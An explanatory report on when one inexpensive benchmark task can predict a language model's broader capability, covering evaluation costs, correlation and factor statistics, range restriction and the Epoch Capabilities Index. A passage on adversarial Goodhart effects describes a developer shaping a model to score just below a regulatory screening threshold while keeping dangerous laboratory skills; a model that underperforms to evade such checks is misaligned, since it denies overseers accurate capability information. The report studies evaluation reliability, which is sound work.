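# When Cheap Single-Task Proxies Predict Broad AI Capability, and When They Break Down

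## What a single-task proxy is and why evaluators use one

A language model is an AI system that produces text. People learn what a model can do mainly by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, so a thorough evaluation runs many of them, which takes money, specialist time and sometimes weeks. A tempting shortcut is to run one inexpensive task and guess the rest from its score, because models that did well on that task in the past also did well on most others. The inexpensive task is called a proxy task, and the target is what the evaluator wants to know about. Targets range from a model's average over forty benchmarks to dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

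### The price of a full evaluation

The cost of an evaluation depends heavily on whether the model only answers questions or acts as an agent, doing long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports model fees for 300 web tasks of $166 for the cheapest agent and about $800 for the most expensive. Running nine coding agents on the 222 tasks of *Video2World* (2026) cost about $9,700 in fees and took 1,044 hours of running time. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and a pass over its multimodal counterpart at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

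Running a suite of benchmarks multiplies these costs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under uniform conditions, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks. Running each combination eight times, to show how reliably the agents succeed, would cost about $320,000. Using the same leaderboard's records, Ndzomga (2026) found in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that testing one agent on a selection of its benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, though a single run of one benchmark, GAIA, cost as much as $2,829.

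Question answering is no longer cheap to test either, at least for the strongest models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, estimated that running Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, cost about $2,200. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running the firm's full ten-benchmark index on that model cost $9,940.

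Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. But evaluators mostly want to test the newest models on the hardest tasks, and that has not become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, while some models had come to cost thousands of dollars. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, concludes from these two trends that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year, but that skipping it is risky because a capability that is expensive today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use.

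Comparing a model with people also takes expert time, because people must be paid to do the same tasks. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Two human attempts at each would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Time is also limited when a model is evaluated before its release. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, had ten business days of access for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5, used five tasks, and looked only at the model's effect on AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model covers that subject as well as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, alignment, resistance to misuse, and many other topics.

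A single task costs almost nothing by comparison. In June 2026 the average task in the Artificial Analysis index cost $0.04 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 on Claude Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison looks at a new model's drawing of a pelican alongside its index score. The cost of a single task also depends on which task it is. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) found in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that an average item from a test about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions.

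### Ranking, estimating and screening

Evaluators use proxies to rank models, to estimate a score they have not measured, or to decide which models need a full evaluation. A proxy can be good enough for one of these uses but not for another. An example with five invented models shows the difference.

| Model | Proxy task | Average on full suite |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 35 | 34 |
| C | 50 | 52 |
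| D | 65 | 48 |
| E | 80 | 71 |

For ranking, only the order matters. The proxy puts the models in the same order as the suite, except that it swaps C and D. A rank correlation measures how closely two orders match, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks, which gives 0.90 here. Kendall's version compares the models in pairs. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order on the proxy and the suite, and one is reversed, so the result is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.80.

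Distances between scores also matter when estimating a score. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, again on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation multiplies each model's distance from the average on one test by its distance from the average on the other, adds up the products, and divides by a term for the overall spread so that the units cancel. The correlation for these models is 0.93. The best-fitting line is 15 plus 0.64 times the proxy score, which predicts 57 for model D, nine points too high.

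Variance explained, or R², measures how much better the line predicts scores than guessing without a proxy would. Guessing the suite average of 47 for every model gives squared errors that total 1,060. The line's squared errors total 138, which is 87% less, so R² is 0.87. When the line is fitted to the same data, R² equals the square of the Pearson correlation. On new models, R² can be negative, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

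To screen models, an evaluator has to choose a threshold, the proxy score at or above which a model goes on to full evaluation. Suppose that a suite score of 50 or more marks a model as dangerous, so that C and E qualify. On the fitted line, a suite score of 50 corresponds to a proxy score of about 55. If the evaluator sets the threshold at 55, D and E go on to full evaluation but C does not. The miss rate, the share of dangerous models that fall below the threshold, is then one half, even though the correlation is 0.93. A threshold of 50 would catch C, but D would still be evaluated needlessly.

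A threshold can also fail even if the models' order stays the same. Suppose a tighter time limit lowered every model's proxy score by 15 points. Neither correlation would change, but C would score 35 and fall below the lower threshold too. This matters for safety rules that use a cheap test to decide whether a model gets an expensive one.

Ndzomga used subsets of tasks to predict full results on eight agent benchmarks, including for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and retries. The subsets predicted agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. With the best selection methods, the Spearman rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every test. R² was 0.90 in the easiest test but fell to 0.65 when the scaffold was new, and to 0.54 when a random fifth of the agents was held out. On one web-browsing benchmark with new scaffolds,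 R² was negative while the rank correlation remained above 0.90. Each subset came from the benchmark it was used to predict, which makes prediction easier than it would be with a proxy from a different field.

### Elicitation and contamination

A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) that an evaluator uses to bring out what the model can do. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 on its index across five effort settings, with the highest setting producing 11 times as much output as the lowest. By comparison, about five points had separated Anthropic's best model from any other developer's in June. A proxy run at default settings may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will perform on the target when someone else uses every tool available.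 The foundation Open Philanthropy counts the effects of such enhancements and the relationships between different capabilities among the things that evaluation researchers do not yet understand.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out, which raises its score without improving the broad capability the score is meant to predict. A suite of forty tests can average out a leak in one of them, but a single-task proxy has no other tests to offset it. Answers can also leak through the scaffold. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard dropped a scaffold from its customer-service benchmark in December 2025 after finding leaked data in its logs.

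### Shortened benchmarks, indices and compute thresholds

A shortened benchmark estimates the result of a full test from a sample of its items. This works well for static questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a method called tinyBenchmarks that cuts MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. It also describes a study of HELM, a large benchmark suite, that produced nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Agent benchmarks can be shortened only by a factor of about 2 to 3.5 before the ranking becomes less accurate. These results don't show whether a single-task proxy works, because the proxy has to predict performance on tasks of a different kind.

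Krumdick and colleagues come closer to that problem. They judge a set of test items by its predictive validity, meaning how well it forecasts results on other tasks. After only 16 items, they could predict models' scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. But their program chose each item from a large pool covering many tasks, based on the model's earlier answers, which an evaluator using one fixed task can't do.

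A composite index combines several benchmarks into one score. The June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index gives 20% of the weight to GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, 16% to command-line tasks, and smaller shares to eight other measures. An index like this is closer to a target than to a proxy, since it costs thousands of dollars to run on a leading model and people check cheap tests against it.

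A training-compute threshold sorts models by how much computation went into training them, without testing their ability. In its comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR recommended preparing for rules that would require developers to report training runs above some threshold of scale, and separately listed stricter security above some threshold of capability. A compute figure is available early, and nobody can raise or lower it by preparing a model for a particular test. But it can't be used to distinguish between two models that were trained with the same amount of computation and different success, which a proxy task is meant to do.

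### Putting many tests on one scale

Using a proxy assumes that models' scores on different tasks are correlated. Evaluators can use two standard techniques to look for this correlation in a table of models' test scores.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the first component accounts for most of the variance, a single number per model nearly reproduces the whole table. The percentage of variance can be misleading, though, especially with few tests. For the two tests in the invented table, rescaled to equal spread, the first component accounts for 97% of the variance, but it would account for 50% even if the tests were unrelated.

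Factor analysis instead assumes that each score is a sum of hidden factors shared by several tests, each multiplied by a weight called a loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. A single factor that accounts for much of the variation across many tasks is called a general factor, and the part of a task's score that it leaves unexplained is the task-specific component. A promising proxy has a high loading on the general factor and a small task-specific component. According to a summary by Krumdick and colleagues, earlier studies using these and related methods suggest that a few factors explain most of the differences between language models.

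Real tables are full of holes, because nobody runs every model on every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which borrows from item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers use to estimate a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. Their equation is

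score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope that says how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Take an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3. GPT-5, whose estimated capability was 2.65 in the paper's units, should score about 88% on it, and the original GPT-4, at 1.60, about 23%.

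Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairings. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, bringing the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, because other models link their tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI scales the published index to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires results on at least four benchmarks to score a model.

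As a check, Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates, which combine multiple benchmarks, to predict METR's time horizons. A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human when a model can complete it at a set success rate. The combined estimates had an R² of 0.85, noticeably better than the median of 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75 by itself. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had an R² of 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high R² is easier to get with so few.

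The paper acknowledges that one number cannot really capture a model's abilities, and the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Gemini models tended to do worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and better on GeoBench. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can raise their models' scores by tuning them for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the real gap between open and proprietary models is wider than the index shows.

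## The statistics of why one task can stand for many, and what breaks it

The Epoch index treats a model's expected score on any benchmark as depending on a single capability number. The one-factor model is a simpler version of the same idea, and it gives exact answers about how well one task should predict another. It splits each score in two:

score = loading × general factor + task-specific component

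To simplify the arithmetic, an analyst standardises each task's scores by subtracting the average over all models and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models spread around that average. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above average. The general factor goes on the same scale. Under the factor model's assumptions, task-specific components are uncorrelated with the general factor and with one another. If a task has a loading of 0.9, the general factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in its scores, and the task's own component accounts for the other 19%.

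The correlation between two standardised tasks is the average, across models, of one score times the other. Each score is the sum of a general component and a task-specific one, so multiplying two scores gives four products. The three that contain a task-specific component average to zero, which leaves the product of the two loadings. A proxy with a loading of 0.9 and a target with a loading of 0.8 therefore correlate at 0.72. If a model scores two standard deviations above average on the proxy, the best guess for its target score is 1.44 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of about 0.69.

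A proxy predicts a broad average better than it predicts a single task. If the target is the mean of forty other tasks, each with a loading of 0.8, their task-specific components mostly cancel, so the mean correlates at 0.99 with the general factor and at 0.89 with the proxy. A narrow target with a loading of 0.4 would correlate with the same proxy at only 0.36. An evaluator who checks a proxy against a large suite therefore learns little about how well it predicts one unusual ability.

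### Spearman's schoolchildren

The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). Spearman tested children at a village school and boys at a preparatory school on how finely they could tell apart musical tones, shades of grey or weights. He compared the results with their school ranks and, in the village, with how clever their teacher and schoolmates thought they were.

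We can check the one-factor model with his table for the preparatory school. If every correlation is a product of two loadings, a subject's correlation with classics divided by its correlation with English should be the same for every subject, because the subject's own loading cancels. The ratio is nearly the same for French (1.24), telling tones apart (1.22) and music (1.24), but clearly lower for mathematics (1.09).

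Spearman concluded that tests of quite different abilities each estimate one common function. He also proposed what would now be called a quick single-task proxy: telling tones apart. After he corrected for measurement error, this skill correlated at 0.94 with general intelligence, compared with 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for musical talent. He thought that a few minutes with a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, were almost as informative about a child as the child's rank in arithmetic.

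Correcting for unreliable measurement can make a proxy look better than it is in use. Spearman divided the correlation between two abilities by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, meaning how well repeated measurements of each agree. To show that this worked, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, the man's rounds with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The formula gives 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is right because both had aimed at the same bands. But anyone using only the woman's hits to predict the man's would still be limited by the observed correlation of 0.52. Likewise, the uncorrected correlation is the relevant one for an evaluator who runs a small proxy task once.

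Tasks can also share something beyond the general factor. Spearman found that Latin translation and Latin grammar had more in common with each other than with French, and that the two French subjects likewise had more in common with each other than with Latin. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises later surveys of human testing, which put a layer of broad abilities between the general factor and the individual tests. Two coding benchmarks may also correlate more strongly than their loadings on the general factor imply. If so, a coding proxy checked mostly against coding tasks will look more general than it is.

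### Comparing models of similar ability

The correlation between scores on two tasks depends on which models the analyst compares. Models ranging from the weakest to the strongest differ much more in general ability than in task-specific skill, so the correlation is high. This year's leading models are closer in general ability but may differ as much as ever in task-specific skill, which lowers the correlation. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

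If the line relating the target to the proxy keeps the same slope, and the points scatter around it as widely as before, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the full group and u is the narrow group's spread on the proxy divided by the full group's. The numerator is the part of the target's spread that the proxy still accounts for. The denominator is the target's whole spread in the narrow group, including the scatter of 1 − r², which has not shrunk. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the result is 0.27/0.513, or about 0.53.

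| Spread on the proxy, compared with the full group | Full-group correlation 0.90 | Full-group correlation 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Three tenths | 0.53 | 0.30 |

With r = 0.9, the proxy's typical error is 0.44 of the full group's standard deviation on the target, in both the full group and the narrow one. But the target's spread in the narrow group is only 0.51 on the same scale, so the errors there are nearly as large as the differences between models. The proxy still separates strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two leading models is better.

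Adding old, weak models to an analysis raises the correlation between any two benchmarks, whatever they test. Krakauer points out that language models, unlike the people in a psychologist's sample, come in a series in which each is meant to improve on the last. Early models therefore tend to score lower than later ones on every benchmark. Scores near a benchmark's ceiling lower its correlation with other benchmarks, because the models hardly differ on it.

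### Training for the proxy

The calculation so far assumes that nobody is trying to change the proxy score for its own sake. Suppose developers start training for the task, and each model's score rises by an amount unrelated to its ability. If these gains vary between models as much as the original scores did, the variance of the proxy doubles from 1 to 2. The proxy's covariance with the target stays the same, but its standard deviation grows by a factor of √2, so the correlation falls from 0.72 to 0.72/√2, or about 0.51.

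How much tuning weakens the proxy depends on which developers tune harder. The proxy's correlation with the target drops to about 0.31 if developers of weaker models do, so that the gains correlate with the general factor at −0.5, but only to 0.66 if developers of stronger models do and that correlation is +0.5. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for benchmarks, which suggests the worse case to the extent that those models are also the weaker ones.

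If every model's score rises by the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.72, but the old threshold becomes wrong, as it did for the five invented models under the tighter time limit. Raising the threshold by the same amount fixes this only if every developer has trained for the task. A model from a developer who hasn't could be well above average and still not qualify.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

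The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, a name people now use for several different problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four kinds, according to how the link between a measure and a goal breaks.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever somebody picks the highest scorers on an imperfect measure, because high scorers tend to be lucky as well as good. It can happen without bad intent or training for the test. If the best of fifty models scores 2 on a proxy with a loading of 0.9, its expected general ability is only 1.8, and part of its lead is specific to the proxy task. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking a basketball team by height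 and calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat. An evaluator who knows the correlation can shrink the prediction towards the average, as in the estimate of 1.44 for the target.

In extremal Goodhart, scores move outside the range where the relationship was observed. An evaluator might fit a straight line to models that scored between 20 and 60 on a set of logic puzzles, then use it for a model that scores 98. The true relationship may be a curve that looks straight over the lower range. Or the task may measure something else at the top, because once every model can solve the puzzles, the remaining differences could come from formatting slips and errors in the answer key. Shrinking the estimate doesn't help, because the relationship itself has changed. *Embedded Agency* notes that this change may come with little or no warning.

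Causal Goodhart comes from an intervention by the person who relies on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two correlated tests. The scores are correlated partly because some students are better at taking tests in general. If the teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, students will differ less in that skill, and the correlation will probably fall. A developer can cause the same problem by using a multiple-choice proxy to guide its work and drilling all its models in the answer format. The models' scores on other multiple-choice tests may well rise too, but the proxy becomes less useful for predicting which model is best at anything else. In the extreme case, the developer trains on the answers, and the score rises with no effect on ability.

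Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims manipulates the proxy. If a regulator announces that a score of 50 on a chemistry quiz triggers an expensive evaluation, a developer has a reason to deliver a model that scores 49. The developer could remove the quiz's topics from the training data while leaving the model's practical laboratory skills intact. Developers who want to top a public leaderboard have the opposite incentive, so developers could inflate scores on the same task for advertising and deflate them for regulators.

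El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the distribution of gaps between measure and goal, and that long tails, where very large gaps are not especially rare, favour Goodhart's law.

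Evaluators should worry about the tails even when the correlation looks strong, because a proxy can still miss almost all of the most capable models. Suppose heavy tuning raises the proxy scores of one model in a hundred by five standard deviations, regardless of ability, and the other models gain nothing. The correlation with the target falls only from 0.72 to 0.64, but about 95% of the models in the top 1% of proxy scores will be tuned ones with close to average ability.

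### Practice effects in human testing

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades, because people who retake a mental test usually do better. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes: the person's ability has improved, distractions such as unfamiliarity matter less, or the person has learned skills and strategies that help only on that test. Only the first would justify a higher estimate of how the person will do on other tasks.

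Some gains are nearly equal across people, like the equal gain described earlier. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, 203 people took a test battery three times, and their overall scores rose by about 10 IQ points at each retest. The rate of improvement did not differ significantly between people, so someone who scored 100 at the first session could expect about 120 at the third and much the same rank in the group. On the speed and creativity parts, however, some people improved significantly faster than others, which can change the ranking.

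Te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2007), in *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests*, asked whether practice on IQ tests raises the general factor, g. They used the method of correlated vectors, which correlates the subtests' loadings on g with their average gains on retesting. If practice raised g itself, the subtests with the highest loadings should improve most. Across 64 retest studies, the correlation was −1.00 after statistical corrections, so the subtests that best measured g improved least.

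That number is surprisingly neat, and the method behind it is disputed. In *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores*, Wicherts applied the method to the 60 items of a well-known pattern-finding test and showed that it could wrongly support an explanation in terms of g. He studied differences between groups of people, and his criticism concerns data from single items. The 64 studies compared whole subtests, so it doesn't directly refute their result. Defenders of the method replied that he had ignored its meta-analytic version, which corrects for sampling error, unreliable measurement and restricted range. An earlier comparison also produced awkward evidence, since the gains from coaching fitted the expected pattern but the gains from plain practice did not.

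Evidence beyond correlated vectors also supports this conclusion. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews studies that check whether test items still relate to the underlying abilities in the same way after practice. Coaching raises scores by 0.33 to 0.64 standard deviations, and practice on sample items raises them by 0.22 to 0.40. The gains stay within the narrow abilities trained. Sommer and Arendasy favor the explanation that people gradually learn which solution strategy suits which kind of item. This would also explain why people often gain almost as much on a retest that changes only the surface of the items as on an identical one. If models have likewise learned the strategy for a leaked proxy task, evaluators should expect scores to stay inflated after they rewrite its names and numbers.

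I would expect the human evidence to carry over only in part.

A developer can retrain a whole model on millions of examples, which can change it far more than a few hours of practice change a person. Whether the effects of that training carry over to other tasks depends on why the tasks correlate.

### Why a general factor might exist

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of these abilities at once.

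A table of benchmark scores looks much the same in both worlds, but the results differ when a developer trains one task alone. Suppose the proxy has a loading of 0.9, the target has a loading of 0.8, and training raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. In the deep world, the general ability must have risen by a full standard deviation, so the target rises by 0.8, while in the contingent world the target doesn't move. The old correlation of 0.72 is real in both, but in the contingent world it reflects how developers have spread their effort and lasts only as long as they keep spreading it that way.

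The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent view, based partly on a principal component analysis of Epoch AI's data. The first component looked like general capability. The second was only borderline significant, and models scored high on it if they were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and some advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Burnham considers this weak evidence and finds developers' heavy spending on specialised training data more suggestive, though they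 might buy such data even if training on it generalised well.

He suggests testing the question with an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on, to see whether it follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual. People also tend to notice new benchmarks on which the top models do badly, which would bias the sample.

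Psychologists have argued over the same question about people. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary of test scores from g as a real capacity that causes them, and lists several theories that accept the summary but reject the cause. In one, proposed by Godfrey Thomson in 1916, each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. If a proxy uses a random 81% of a large pool of unrelated, equally important skills, and a target uses a random 64%, their scores will correlate at √(0.81 × 0.64), which is 0.72 again, even though there is no general ability. Training on the proxy would then help the target to the extent that it improved skills both tasks use. So there could be a world between Burnham's two, in which transfer is partial and uneven.

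Counting factors won't settle the matter. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that different analyses of language models have found one, two and three factors, and attributes this partly to changes in the models available to test. Training experiments are better evidence because they change one thing and measure what else changes.

### Capability has no natural unit

All the arithmetic so far has assumed that a difference of one standard deviation is the same amount of ability wherever it occurs. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability justifies this assumption. A benchmark score can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because nobody knows how points on the test convert into the ability being tested. For example, someone who gets six out of ten questions right on a mathematics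 test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

Composite scales have the same problem. In the Epoch index, the S-shaped curve that turns capability into expected scores also determines how far apart two models are. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0 and 1 fits the benchmark data about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. He concedes that switching between such curves would barely change the broad picture. His more serious objection is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

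METR measures time horizons in minutes, which seem like a natural unit, but equal gains in minutes may not be equal gains in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 293 minutes with a 50% success rate, and Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 719 minutes at the same rate. If minutes of task length were units of capability, the gain between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds hard to believe. He points out that the time horizon doubles with roughly every 6 percentage points gained on METR's set of tasks, so the same results rise steadily in percentage points but exponentially in minutes.

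The choice of scale affects some statistics about proxies and not others. The five invented models in the previous section had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 between the proxy and the suite. Converting the suite scores to a scale whose values double with every ten points, as a time horizon might, lowers that correlation to 0.82. Spearman's rank correlation stays at 0.90 because the order of the models hasn't changed. The same models also stay above any given threshold when it is converted to the new scale. The range restriction formula depends on the scale, and so does any claim that a proxy's errors have grown or that capability growth is accelerating.

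Lewis also worries that the set of tests shifts along with the models it measures, because benchmark designers pick tasks that separate the current leading models. If many new benchmarks test difficult coding, the general factor gives more weight to coding, and models that are good at coding appear to pull ahead. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which might account for part of the apparent acceleration in the Epoch index that year. He calls this far from conclusive, because the newer tests could just be better. The same shift in tests could change a proxy's loading on the general factor even if neither the proxy task nor the models changed.

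Thermometers once had a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates and so give slightly different temperature scales. Physicists overcame it by refining their instruments and their theory together. Lewis thinks AI is harder, because different measures show progress following different shapes and there are few fixed points like freezing and boiling. For now, he prefers to ask specific questions and answer each with a directly relevant measure, such as insurance premiums or the number of cyber incidents. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* similarly recommends tracking particular milestones directly instead of combining them into one number. An evaluator can do this with a proxy by checking which concrete tasks models at each score have completed.

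## How strongly benchmark scores agree across all models

Several teams have measured how closely benchmarks agree by collecting scores for every model they could find. Rank correlations are a good first measure because they depend only on the order of the models, so it doesn't matter if benchmarks report scores in different units.

Epoch AI calculated Spearman correlations between benchmarks in its public database, using a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A benchmark therefore typically predicts how models rank on benchmarks in other categories almost as well as on benchmarks in its own.

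The matrix covers 15 benchmarks, and the higher median is for pairs from the same category, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Epoch AI's description of the matrix gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and swaps the two medians in one sentence.

With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would still show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over 105 pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, but less reliable than a median from 105 independent studies, because many of the pairs share models and benchmarks.

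Epoch AI also correlated each benchmark with its capability index, the ECI. The median correlation was 0.90, and the range was 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are somewhat inflated because Epoch AI uses each benchmark's own scores to fit the index. Even if 15 tests were completely uncorrelated, each would correlate at 0.26 with their average because the average includes it.

The inflation is small for a typical benchmark and larger for an unusual one. If 15 tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, including a test in the average raises its correlation with that average only from 0.84 to 0.86. If one test correlates at just 0.3 with the others, including it raises its correlation from 0.35 to 0.42. So the median of 0.90 is probably close to right, but the 0.46 for the outlying benchmark is probably too high. A fair check would be to refit the index without the benchmark being tested.

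### One factor or several

Factor analysis can show whether this agreement comes from one shared dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied it to Artificial Analysis's scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than would be expected from random data of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

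The three researchers thought such benchmarks largely measure the same thing, so they built a new one from three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the model completes a grid of patterns. In the second, it looks for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already ruled out. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Ten models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97.

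A single new test could give a very different result. Scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B solved about 49% of these puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%. The same puzzles correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, but that correlation depends heavily on one model, because only six models had scores on both tests and only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 10% on ARC-AGI-2.

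Two earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from the HELM suite and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (mainly predicting the next word of ordinary text). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The factor model fitted rather poorly, as they expected with so few language models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors.

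Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, left after removing near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. The average correlation among the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in typical studies of people. Their final factor model had one general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a weaker factor shared by the tests of knowledge and reading. The structure they had expected, with four group factors beneath a general one, didn't work.

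The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues included several next-word prediction tasks, and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) tends to make models worse at these. In their data, instruction tuning correlated at −0.50 with the language modelling factor and at +0.44 with the reasoning factor. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, which were not instruction-tuned, scored highest on language modelling and were mediocre at reasoning. Ilić and Gignac included no next-word prediction tasks. Nine of their 12 tests came from parts of one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and they acknowledge that the similarity of their tests may have inflated the general factor.

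The methods also differed. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Another analyst could describe the same data as a general factor with three narrower ones beneath it. If 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, the first principal component must account for more than half of the variance. Both studies therefore found a strong common dimension, and the main difference is that one included tasks on which some developers' training had pushed scores in the opposite direction.

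More recent data show a similar pattern across many more benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, using two factors gave the best predictions. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variance in the largest sets of models and benchmarks with no missing scores. Burnham also found a large first component and a small second one in Epoch AI's data.

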